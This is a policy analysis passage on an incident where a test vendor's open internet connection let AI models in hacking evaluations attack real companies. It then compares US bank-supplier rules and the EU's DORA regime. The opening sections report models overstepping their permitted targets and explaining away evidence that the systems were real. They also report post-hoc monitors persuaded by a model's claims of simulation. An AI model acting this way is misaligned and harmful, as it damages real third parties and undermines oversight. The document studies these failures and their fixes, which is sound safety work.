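Constantin argues that the story is about managing a supplier, because it involves one misconfigured environment rather than four developers losing control of four models, which would be a story about what AI can do. In July Anthropic similarly called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, noting that Claude had been told to attack a target in a simulation and seemed to believe that everything it found was simulated.

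By September Anthropic had changed its mind and judged the conduct misaligned. It cited the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and their willingness to risk harm to finish the task. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

Much of the evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model partway through the incident, changed some of its information, and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

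The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. During the incident, the internal research model stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real, which looked encouraging in July. But it kept attacking on most reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped when it realised that it had reached real companies, but Google has not published comparable experiments.

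Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

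Irregular argues that the name-clash incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a good argument about the models' ability but a weaker one about their behaviour, since models that were all capable of an attack differed greatly in how often they carried one out.

Still, Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. A better-behaved model might also have prevented them, but evaluators cannot assume good behavior, because developers commission these tests partly because they do not yet know how a new model will behave. The environment therefore has to be safe even if the model behaves badly.

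### Did sharing a vendor help?

Sharing a vendor exposed the developers to the same fault, but it also helped spread the warning. OpenAI learned of its incident six days after Anthropic began its review, and Meta says it knew nothing until Irregular contacted it. If each developer had used a separate vendor with a similar fault, Anthropic's discovery would have given the other vendors no direct evidence about their own environments, though some might have checked after reading Anthropic's announcement.

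A shared vendor also sees more runs than any one client, which matters when a problem is rare. Take Irregular's upper limit of one incident in 10,000 simulations, and suppose that each of four developers runs 5,000. The chance that a given developer has at least one incident is:

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The chance that at least one incident appears somewhere in the combined 20,000 runs is:

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

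The vendor's combined records are therefore more than twice as likely to contain evidence of the problem, but this helps only if someone searches them. Irregular's environments had been producing incidents since January, yet a client found them before Irregular did, through a large search that a smaller developer might not have had the resources for.

The warning also came too late to prevent any of the known break-ins. Sharing a vendor helped end the failure, but it also spread the failure to all four developers. If each developer had used a different vendor and only one vendor had been at fault, the other three developers would have avoided the problem.

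### Repairs

Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of conditions. By default, each test must run in a hardened sandbox, a computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator should verify this before each test. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned targets.

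Before starting, the evaluator should let the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The evaluator should also confirm that the exercise has a solution. This matters for safety as well as fair scoring, because both Opus 4.7 and the internal research model turned to real systems after they had trouble reaching their simulated targets.

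The prompt's wording has to change too. Anthropic wants evaluators to list the permitted targets and actions, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false, and a model that trusts it may conclude that the real systems it finds are fake.

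Evaluators must also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the test, and end any run that goes out of bounds. Checking the reasoning alone would not be enough. When Anthropic ran some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that reviewed reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

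These conditions deal with most of what went wrong, and they may also benefit other clients, because if Irregular seals an environment for Anthropic, every developer that uses it is safer. But the conditions leave much of the checking to the evaluator. Anthropic also wants long escape attempts before a large evaluation begins, which will be hard to fit into a 48-hour turnaround. Unless developers allow more time, their vendors will be under pressure to cut the checks short.

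OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. It planned to look at how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides whether to allow internet access or reduced safeguards. It would also set clearer rules for stopping a test and reporting an incident. It promised to bring other developers, independent evaluators and government institutes together to discuss shared practices. Without some agreement on these, a vendor could have to follow different rules for each client.

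Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also intends to recheck its fictional company names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after a test is designed. Woodward pointed out that rechecking would not fix a failure to spot a domain that already existed, and Irregular had also blamed human oversight. He criticised the company for giving no deadlines, named owners or measures of success by which outsiders could judge the repairs.

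A promised white paper on running cyber evaluations safely might supply some of these details. OpenAI mentioned the paper on August 4. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo said in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that the company was shifting its focus from what had happened to helping the industry prepare for stronger models. In early November, Irregular was still working on the paper and had not announced a publication date.

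METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently. It can examine transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Irregular is auditing its own test environments.

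## United States: examining the companies that serve banks

American bank regulators can inspect a bank's supplier without permission, whereas METR needed Anthropic's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Since 1962 the law has let regulators examine an outside company's work for a bank as if the bank had done the work itself.

### The Bank Service Company Act

Congress passed the act when few small banks could afford a computer. It let banks jointly own a company that sorted cheques, posted interest and kept accounts for them. It also covered independent firms that did such work under contract.

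Under section 1867 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a bank's regulator can regulate and examine a supplier's performance of a covered service "to the same extent" as if the bank had performed it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. Before 1978, a bank could not use a supplier until both had given the regulator satisfactory assurances that the regulator could examine the work. Now the regulator's authority applies without those assurances once the supplier takes the job.

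Three agencies can each examine the companies that serve the banks they supervise: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A large supplier usually serves banks supervised by all three, so the agencies coordinate through a joint council, and one of them leads each examination.

US banking agencies examine only some of the companies that supply banks. In September 2026 they explained how they choose among core providers, the companies that run a small bank's accounts, payments and online banking. According to the law firm Nutter (2026), the agencies consider how open a provider is, what its contracts contain and how much it invests in technology. These factors affect whether a provider enters the examination programme, and how often and how thoroughly it is examined.

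The agencies also give their examination reports to client banks, and the banks must keep them confidential. A small bank that could never send its own inspectors can therefore learn about weaknesses that the supplier might not disclose, while Irregular's clients had no equivalent reports.

The orders the agencies can issue depend partly on who owns the supplier. A service company owned by banks comes under the same enforcement law as a bank, so its regulator can fine it or order it to stop a practice. The act is vaguer about independent suppliers, letting the agencies issue any regulations and orders necessary to carry out its purposes. The agencies can also put pressure on the client bank. In their September statement, they added that some core providers may be "institution-affiliated parties", a legal category that could make a provider liable for a client bank's violations.

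Enforcement often depends on showing an "unsafe or unsound practice", and in August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule defining that phrase. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes the definition as a higher bar. Within about two weeks, the agencies claimed wider authority over suppliers and two of them made a main ground for enforcement harder to show.

The act also covers a problem like the one raised by OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire. A bank-owned service company must not unreasonably discriminate against a bank because that bank competes with one of the owners. The company may charge the bank the full cost of the service, or turn it away if a comparable service is available elsewhere at a competitive price. A similar rule could have kept Goodfire open to OpenAI's rivals, but those rivals might still have refused to show Goodfire their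 unreleased models.

### Managing a supplier, stage by stage

Banks must still check their own suppliers, even when regulators examine those suppliers. In June 2023 the three agencies issued joint guidance stressing that a bank remains responsible for work it hands to others (Federal Register, 2023). The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management* (2023) describes the guidance as following the five-stage life cycle of a bank's relationship with an outside company.

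During planning, before it chooses a supplier, the bank works out why it wants outside help, what could go wrong and how it would supervise the supplier. It also considers how it would move the work to another company or bring it in-house. This begins an exit plan, a prepared way to leave a supplier without losing the function it performs. The bank has the most freedom at this stage because it can still reject an arrangement that would be hard to leave.

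During due diligence, the bank investigates a candidate's finances, experience, key staff, security and subcontractors, and its ability to keep working through a disruption. If the candidate withholds some of this information, the bank should look for other evidence and decide whether it can accept the remaining uncertainty. A developer vetting a hacking-test vendor could ask who checks that the test network is closed, and how.

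The contract then makes the bank's expectations binding. The agencies suggest terms on performance, audits, incident reports, backup arrangements, subcontracting and how either side can end the relationship. The contract should also state that regulators can examine the work.

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the supplier. The bank checks that the service is still good enough and that the supplier's controls still work, and it reports serious problems to senior managers. The agencies expect a bank to take the most care with "critical activities", whose failure could expose the bank to significant risk or seriously affect its customers.

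When a contract with a supplier ends, the bank moves the work to another supplier, does it in-house or stops doing it. It has to get its data back, cut off the old supplier's access and pay for the change. If the supplier has collapsed, the bank must do all this without the supplier's help, which is why the agencies want banks to plan for it at the start.

On September 11, 2026, the agencies and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, proposed replacing this nonbinding guidance with a shorter set of principles, also nonbinding. They said people had often read the 2023 version as a checklist and applied it without regard to the actual risk. Comments are open until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance still stands.

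The proposal would drop the category of critical activities and ask banks to judge each relationship by how likely and how large the harm would be. It would also relax the expectation that a bank list all its suppliers. The agencies' examples of low-risk services that a bank might not list in detail include auditing and legal advice, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

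Leaving auditors off the list may be sensible for a bank, but it would be a poor model for AI developers. Evaluators closely resemble auditors, so a developer following the same approach might leave them off too. Irregular could then have been missing from the records of all four developers whose models used its faulty environment, and anyone looking for a shared dependency would start with those records.

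The proposal also lets banks share the work of checking suppliers, for example through a consortium or a standard-setting organisation. The FDIC wants to help create such an organisation. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) says the organisation would help certify whether suppliers meet federal guidelines. *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reported that the checks would be voluntary and that the FDIC was still in early talks with trade groups in August. Certification would save hundreds of banks from repeating the same investigation, but a certifier's mistake could mislead all of them.

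### Reporting incidents

In November 2021 the three agencies adopted a rule on reporting serious incidents. Unlike the guidance, it is binding, and it sets separate duties for banks and their suppliers.

Morrison Foerster's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Long-Awaited Computer Security Incident Notice Rules* explains that a bank must notify its regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that a "notification incident" has occurred. This is an incident that has disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, service to a large share of the bank's customers, a major part of its business, or operations on which the country's financial stability depends. Because the 36 hours start when the bank makes that determination, a bank that needs a week to understand a problem can still meet the deadline.

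The FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) requires a supplier to alert a contact at each affected bank "as soon as possible" after determining that an incident has seriously disrupted a covered service for at least four hours, or is likely to. Scheduled maintenance is exempt. The rule does not require the supplier to tell regulators, but if one supplier's failure seriously disrupts fifty banks, the banks' separate reports to regulators should soon reveal the connection.

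A literal copy of the rule would not have covered the fault at Irregular, because the open connection did not interrupt the service. The tests kept producing results while models attacked real companies. An AI version would need a different trigger, such as a model escaping its test environment or a flaw that makes earlier results unreliable.

Anthropic had identified three incidents by July 24, so with that trigger and a 36-hour limit, it would have had to tell a regulator by about July 26. If the other developers had reported as quickly after hearing from Irregular, the regulator would have known by early August that the fault affected four companies. The public did not learn about Google until September 18. But a reporting rule would not have revealed the fault before July, because nobody had found anything to report until then.

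### Concentration and bargaining power

In February 2023 the US Treasury published the *Treasury Cloud Report*, a study of how financial companies use cloud computing, which means renting computing power and storage from another company's data centres. The report covers six challenges: concentration, contract negotiations, poor transparency, a shortage of skilled staff and tools, exposure to outages, and conflicting rules in different countries.

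Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud market, so an incident at one of them could affect many financial companies at once. Finextra's *US Treasury launches cloud services steering committee* reports that the study concluded this concentration probably extends across banking, securities and insurance. But regulators lacked the data to assess how much an incident would hurt the sector. Treasury set up a committee of agencies to improve cooperation among regulators and with industry.

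Treasury also warned that because there are so few providers, they may have "outsized bargaining power", especially over smaller institutions. This weakens the approach in the 2023 guidance, which advises banks on which contract terms to seek, because a small bank has little power to insist on terms such as the right to audit Amazon.

Core providers present the same problem, and the agencies have paid them more attention since 2025. A survey cited by the OCC (2025) found that the three largest served more than 70 per cent of depository institutions in 2022, and that the largest alone served 42 per cent. Treating these as market shares, the other two had at least 28 per cent between them. The three companies' contribution to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index is smallest if those two were equal:

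42² + 14² + 14² = 2,156

That is slightly above the rough score of 2,018 for the whole AI evaluation market and less than half the 5,200 for hacking tests.

Banks and financial technology companies asked the OCC in January 2026 to supervise core providers more closely. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Urge OCC to Increase Scrutiny of Core Service Providers* (2026) reports their complaint that providers can be a "bottleneck", making it hard for banks to switch providers or add another company's product. Some providers charge "deconversion" fees when a bank moves its accounts elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) notes that an exit strategy is of little use to a bank that cannot leave its provider.

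In September, the agencies responded by expecting less of banks and more of providers. Under the proposed guidance, a bank with little negotiating power could accept an imperfect contract if it could tolerate the remaining risk. In the joint statement, the agencies tell providers that unclear pricing, unsupported exit fees and excessive limits on connecting other companies' products can affect how closely they are examined.

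In AI evaluation, developers are the customers, and they hold most of the bargaining power because they control access to their models. Anthropic, for example, could ask all its outside hacking testers to accept new containment conditions. A regulator would have more reason to protect evaluators' independence from developers than to protect developers from their evaluators.

### The attack on ION

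On January 31, 2023, eight days before Treasury published its cloud study, a lesser-known supplier of financial software, ION Group, had to shut off some of its services after attackers seized control of its servers. The attack hit its cleared derivatives division, which provides the software that brokers use to place and process trades in contracts such as futures. In a cleared trade, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and takes on the risk that either will fail to pay.

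The outage affected 42 clients, according to WatersTechnology's *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*. CME Group, which runs a large clearing house, estimated that it affected about 20 per cent of its 67 member firms, or roughly 13. An outage at one specialist had therefore disrupted a sizeable part of a market in which its clients competed.

Insurance Journal's *The Hack That Upended Derivatives Trading Spurs Calls for Action* (2023) reported that ION's clients, which normally cleared hundreds of billions of dollars in trades every day, had to process them manually. Some then struggled to send timely and accurate data to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator. On February 16 the CFTC (2023) postponed its weekly Commitments of Traders report, which shows what positions different groups of traders hold. The delay also affected people who had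 never used ION's software but relied on the report for official information.

American Banker's *Ransomware attack on ION Trading shows markets' vulnerability to hackers* reported the week after the attack that ION's systems were running again, but only after LockBit, the criminal group responsible, said that ION had paid a ransom. The official data took longer, and Insurance Journal reported more than a month after the attack that the CFTC was still catching up. A recovery plan that ended when the supplier's software restarted would not have covered most of the delay.

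ION Group is much larger than Irregular or METR and has many other businesses, but the division that failed is more like an AI evaluator than Amazon or Microsoft is. A cloud company sells general computing power from many sites, and a customer can spread its work among those sites. ION's division did one specialised job for a few dozen clients, who could not quickly install another company's software. Irregular also does a specialised job for competing clients. A failure at either company can deprive outsiders of information they rely on, which is market data for ION and test results for Irregular.

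The comparison with ION works best when a supplier suddenly stops working. ION's clients knew about the outage at once, whereas Irregular's open connection went unnoticed for months. The brokers also had a better fallback in one respect, because trades they processed by hand were still valid. A developer that loses its evaluator can run the tests itself, but the results are no longer independent.

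### Whether existing powers reached ION

Existing powers covered ION only in part. Bank regulators can examine the covered services that a supplier provides to a bank, or to a subsidiary or affiliate that they also examine. Those services could have included some of ION's work for brokers owned by banks. But many brokers answer mainly to the CFTC, and the act does not let the CFTC examine their suppliers.

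The CFTC therefore concentrated on ION's clients. It pushed for futures and swaps dealers to vet and oversee their suppliers more carefully, and to have plans for responding to a cyber incident from the first day. The Futures Industry Association, a trade group, set up a task force on protections against attacks on suppliers. According to WatersTechnology, an advisory committee heard that the CFTC believed it could "play a more direct role" in cyber security practices.

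Credit unions have a similar gap because Congress let the NCUA's temporary power to examine their suppliers expire at the end of 2001, although credit unions and banks often buy from the same companies. In the United States, whether regulators can examine a supplier therefore depends on which regulator its customers have, whereas the European Union and the United Kingdom can designate a supplier and oversee it directly.

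Bank regulators also oversee suppliers through the banks they already examine. No American agency regularly examines AI developers in the same way, so extending the 1962 act's approach to Irregular or METR would first require a regulator with the power to examine their clients.

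## European Union: designating critical technology providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets European Union financial regulators designate the most important technology suppliers and oversee them directly. It has applied since January 17, 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, clearing houses and most other financial companies. Because one law covers nearly all of these companies, a supplier like ION faces the same test for designation whether its clients are brokers, banks or both.

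Under DORA, which covers information and communications technology (ICT), regulators designate some suppliers as critical ICT providers. Banks' dependence on outside technology is growing quickly. Tuominen (2026), a member of the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), reported in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that cloud services rose from around 4 per cent of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2025.

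The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) designate and oversee the providers. The ESAs are the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). National supervisors still supervise the financial firms, and the European Central Bank (ECB) still supervises the largest banks.

### From contract registers to a published list

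The process starts with the registers that Article 28 of DORA requires every financial firm to keep. Each register lists all the firm's contracts for ICT services and separates those that support a "critical or important function" from the rest. Broadly, a function is critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The firm must report to its supervisor on its contracts at least once a year and hand over the full register on request.

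The three authorities pool this information from across the EU, so they can see how many firms rely on the same supplier, which no single firm could work out from its own contracts. If AI developers had filed similar registers, a regulator could have known before July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all used Irregular.

The quality of the pooled data depends on the registers, however. Santa Purgaile, deputy governor of the Bank of Latvia, wrote in the same issue of *The Eurofi Magazine* as Tuominen that many firms, especially those outside banking, had struggled to create and maintain them.

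The authorities first use a numerical screen to rule out most suppliers, then use their judgement to assess the rest. They notify any supplier they consider critical, and it has six weeks to object in writing. If the objection does not persuade them, they designate the supplier and begin overseeing it within a month. The supplier must tell its financial customers about the designation. The first round took from April to November 2025, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the authorities must update the list every year.

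Some suppliers are exempt, including financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms, companies that serve only their own corporate group, and suppliers that work in only one member state for financial firms that operate only there. An unlisted supplier can apply to join the list, and the authorities have six months to decide. A designated company from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms may no longer use it.

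### The thresholds, applied to an invented provider

Article 31 sets out four criteria for designation:

- how much damage a large failure at the supplier would do to financial services;
- how important its customers are to the financial system;
- how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets numerical thresholds for screening providers against these criteria. Reliance has no separate threshold because the other measures already focus on services that support critical or important functions.

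Suppose that a company called Norvik makes software that checks trades for errors and that the EU has 2,000 investment firms with combined assets of €1,000 billion. Norvik has to pass every test in the table.

| Test | Threshold | Norvik |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms in one category that use the supplier | 10 per cent | 240 of 2,000 investment firms, or 12 per cent |
| Share of the same category's assets | 10 per cent | €110 billion of €1,000 billion, or 11 per cent |
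| Systemically important banks among its customers | One global bank, three others, or one other with an importance score above 3,000 | Three banks that are important nationally |
| Other systemically important firms among its customers | One clearing house, trading venue, securities depository or trade repository, or three firms of other kinds | One clearing house |
| Customers that could not easily replace it | 10 per cent of the category with no alternative, or 10 per cent that would find it very hard to switch | No alternative: 90 firms, or 4.5 per cent. Very hard to switch: 220 firms, or 11 per cent |

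Norvik passes narrowly. If its investment-firm customers held €90 billion in assets instead of €110 billion, it would fail the asset test and could not be a critical provider unless it met both 10 per cent thresholds in another category of customer, such as insurers.

The replacement test is harder to meet than it looks, because it measures the customers that would struggle to switch as a share of the whole category, not just of Norvik's own customers. If 120 of Norvik's 240 customers could not easily leave, they would make up only 6 per cent of investment firms, and Norvik would not meet the test. A supplier can therefore be hard to replace for many of its customers and still fall outside oversight.

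None of the tests measures the supplier's own size. A company with a few dozen staff could qualify if enough large firms relied on it, which matters for a field as small as AI evaluation.

In the second step, the authorities look at how badly customers would suffer if Norvik's service stopped, whether the service relies on the same subcontractors as other important services, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider how far Norvik's customers depend on one another. If the three banks settled their trades through the clearing house that uses Norvik, an outage could hit them through both their own software and the clearing house, which would strengthen the case for designation. The case would be weaker if two competitors could take over most of the work within weeks. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for any of these judgements.

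### The first list and the first year

On November 18, 2025 the authorities named 19 critical providers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes services ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services. The table groups the companies using the descriptions in RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

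| Type | Providers |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecoms and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

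Accenture also evaluates AI models for Anthropic, making it the only company that is both a critical ICT provider and an evaluation vendor in this market. But DORA's overseers examine the risks Accenture poses to financial firms, so its work for Anthropic falls outside their main concern.

ION is not on the list, even though its 2023 outage disrupted a sizeable part of the derivatives market. The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* also noted that Cloudflare, which supports much of the internet, and large IT consultancies such as Cognizant and Infosys were missing. The authorities' announcement does not explain individual decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing company failed the numerical screen, persuaded the authorities that it was not critical, or was never a serious candidate.

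Morgan Lewis' *DORA* notes that a global IT outage on the day the list came out drew attention to how many suppliers a financial firm depends on indirectly. The law firm expects overseers to reach some of these suppliers by checking how the designated providers manage their subcontractors.

Officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for the list in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the authorities' joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there was no timetable. The article still cited the 2025 list and reported no new designations.

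If the authorities designated OpenAI or Anthropic, they would treat it as a supplier to banks. They could ask how the company tests its systems and request information about work it outsources, so they might learn something about its evaluation vendors. But they would be looking for threats to financial firms, which are only some of the dangers that AI evaluators test for.

There is little evidence yet about how well the oversight works, because it became fully operational only in January 2026. The incident reports that firms file under DORA at least provide a baseline. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per financial firm. FOW (2026) reported that nearly 29 per cent involved technology suppliers, infrastructure operators or other outside organisations, which comes to about 980 incidents.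 Almost a third of all incidents affected more than one country.

These figures are from the year before direct oversight began in earnest. A fall in the share of incidents involving outsiders over the next few years would be some evidence in favour of the regime, though better reporting could push the numbers up at first.

### What the overseers can do

Each critical provider has one of the three authorities as its Lead Overseer, depending on the provider's customers. If banks hold the largest share of those customers' combined assets, the EBA is the Lead Overseer. The EBA leads for all 19 providers, including Bloomberg and LSEG's data business, presumably because banks' balance sheets are so large.

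A joint examination team helps the Lead Overseer with each provider. Its members come from the three authorities and from the supervisors of the provider's customers, and they must have expertise in technology and operational risk. Every year, the Lead Overseer draws up a plan for each provider and shows the provider a draft. The provider then has 15 days to explain how the plan might affect its customers outside finance. Amazon's cloud, for instance, has many such customers.

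The Lead Overseer can ask for contracts, policies, audit reports, incident reports and details of outsourced work. A provider may decline a simple request, but it must comply if the Lead Overseer issues a formal decision. In an investigation, the team can examine and copy records, summon the provider's representatives and interview anyone who agrees to talk. It can also inspect the provider's premises, usually after giving notice, though it can skip the notice in an emergency or if notice would defeat the purpose of the visit.

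To inspect a provider outside the EU, the Lead Overseer must first show that it cannot get what it needs through the provider's EU subsidiary or premises. The provider must then consent, and the foreign authority must not object. If the provider refuses or the authority objects, the Lead Overseer has to rely on the documents it can get and take the gap into account in its recommendations. The European authorities signed a cooperation agreement with their British counterparts in January 2026, which should make some of this work easier.

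After an investigation or inspection, the Lead Overseer has three months to issue recommendations. These can cover contract terms that could create a single point of failure, plans to subcontract work, and security measures such as software updates. The Lead Overseer can also recommend that a provider avoid a particular subcontractor outside the EU if using it would seriously threaten financial stability. Providers do not have to follow these recommendations.

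Under DORA, the Lead Overseer can impose financial penalties on a provider for failing to cooperate with oversight, but not for declining to follow a recommendation. The grounds are withholding information, obstructing an investigation or inspection, and failing to report on what the provider has done about a recommendation. The provider first gets at least 30 days to comply. The penalty can then reach 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months.

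If Norvik had an annual turnover of €365 million, its average daily turnover would be €1 million and the highest possible penalty would be €10,000 a day. Over six months, or about 182 days, that adds up to:

€10,000 × 182 = €1.82 million

This is about 0.5 per cent of annual turnover, whatever the company's size. A provider with something serious to hide might decide to pay, but the Lead Overseer would normally publish the penalty, and the damage to the provider's reputation could cost much more.

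Providers also pay for their own oversight. The authorities planned to charge them fees from 2026, in proportion to each provider's turnover, to cover the full cost, including the examination teams. Huertas and Schmidt, two lawyers at PwC Legal, warn in *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* that providers may try to pass these costs on to their customers.

### Putting pressure on a provider through its customers

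The Lead Overseer cannot order a provider to make a change, but the supervisors of a provider's customers can put financial pressure on it if it refuses. Suppose the Lead Overseer recommends that Norvik move its backup system to a separate site, because one power failure could now stop both copies of its software. Norvik has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't.

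The Lead Overseer passes Norvik's answer to the supervisors of its customers. If Norvik does not answer, or gives a poor explanation, the Lead Overseer publicly names Norvik and describes the problem. The Lead Overseer can choose not to publish if doing so would cause disproportionate damage or threaten financial stability.

The supervisors also tell Norvik's customers about the risk, and the customers must take it into account. A bank might arrange its own backup or negotiate a change to its contract. If a supervisor thinks a bank has done too little, it can warn the bank that a formal decision may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, it can order the bank to suspend some or all of its use of Norvik until the problem is fixed, or to end the contract.

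This approach is less direct than the American one, which lets bank regulators issue orders to suppliers under the 1962 act. It could still be powerful, because Norvik would find the loss of its largest customers much harder to ignore than a recommendation from the EBA, which it might disregard.

The threat of suspension is weakest against the providers that are hardest to replace. Before ordering a suspension, a supervisor must consider whether it would endanger the bank's operations, and must give the bank enough time to carry out its exit plan. Leaving would be very difficult for 220 of Norvik's 240 investment-firm customers, so Norvik's managers might reasonably doubt that supervisors would force so many to go. A partial suspension, such as a ban on using Norvik for a new service, would be easier to carry out, which would make the threat more believable.

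Supervisors in different countries may also disagree. If one suspends Norvik and another does nothing, the pressure on the company weakens. The Lead Overseer can encourage a common response, but its opinions to supervisors are private and non-binding.

### What firms must do themselves

Financial firms remain responsible for their suppliers, whether or not the authorities have designated those suppliers as critical. Before signing any ICT contract, a firm has to investigate the supplier, identify conflicts of interest and consider whether the deal would add to its concentration risk.

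For services that support critical or important functions, Article 29 requires the firm to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether it already has several such contracts with that supplier or closely connected companies. The firm must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, including splitting the work among several suppliers. It must also consider subcontractors, and what would happen to its data if the supplier went bankrupt.

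Article 29 of DORA requires a firm to assess its own dependence on a supplier, but not the whole market's. Ten banks could each reasonably choose the same supplier without having to consider that the other nine had chosen it too. The same could happen with AI evaluators. If Anthropic had applied Article 29 to Irregular, it would have had to consider who else could run its hacking tests, but not how many of its rivals also used Irregular. DORA addresses market-wide dependence mainly through the regulators' pooled registers.

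Article 28 requires exit strategies for services that support critical or important functions. The firm has to identify other suppliers or plan to do the work in-house, and prepare to move its data securely. It should be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking rules or giving its customers a worse service. It has to document, test and regularly review its exit plans, though the article sets no schedule. Contracts must provide a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

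These strategies have to cover a service that gets worse as well as one that fails completely. Contracts must also let a firm leave if its supplier shows weaknesses in managing technology risk, especially in keeping data available, accurate and confidential. Rules like these would suit the problem at Irregular better than the American incident rule, which applies only when a service stops or slows down. Irregular's tests kept producing results, but the open internet connection was a weakness in its risk management.

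Tuominen wrote in March 2026 that some banks were behind on renegotiating supplier contracts and planning for disruptions, more than a year after the rules took effect. The ECB was using on-site inspections to check their progress.

DORA covers only technology services, so a bank's other suppliers need separate rules. The EBA published new guidelines for them in September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management*, 2026). AI evaluation vendors supply test environments, which are technology, but also audits and expert opinions, which arguably are not, so a similar law for AI would have to specify whether it covered them.

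### Criticisms of the regime

Many of the doubts about DORA arise because a provider can refuse a recommendation. Most of the largest cloud companies are American, and WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* reported that risk managers were unsure how far EU regulators could make foreign technology giants comply. The issue became more pressing in December 2026. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported that regulators heard calls that month to act on big technology companies' slow or careless patching of known security flaws. A Lead Overseer can make recommendations about patching but cannot order a company to install a patch.

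Supporters can reply that few companies want a public dispute with the supervisors of their best customers. Recommendations can also be more flexible than orders, which is useful when regulators know less about a system than the people who run it. Google Cloud, one of the 19, has publicly welcomed direct oversight but noted that technology companies work differently from financial firms. It would be more persuasive if a large provider had made an expensive change it initially resisted, but no such case has come to light so far.

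Designation could also mislead customers into thinking that regulators have approved a provider. Morgan Lewis expects some providers to argue that official oversight should reassure their customers, and RegTech Analyst warns that they may use it to resist customers' demands for audits. AI companies have shown interest in joining the list even though designation brings fees and inspections, which suggests that the status has some commercial value. However, they may only want to prepare for rules they expect to face anyway.

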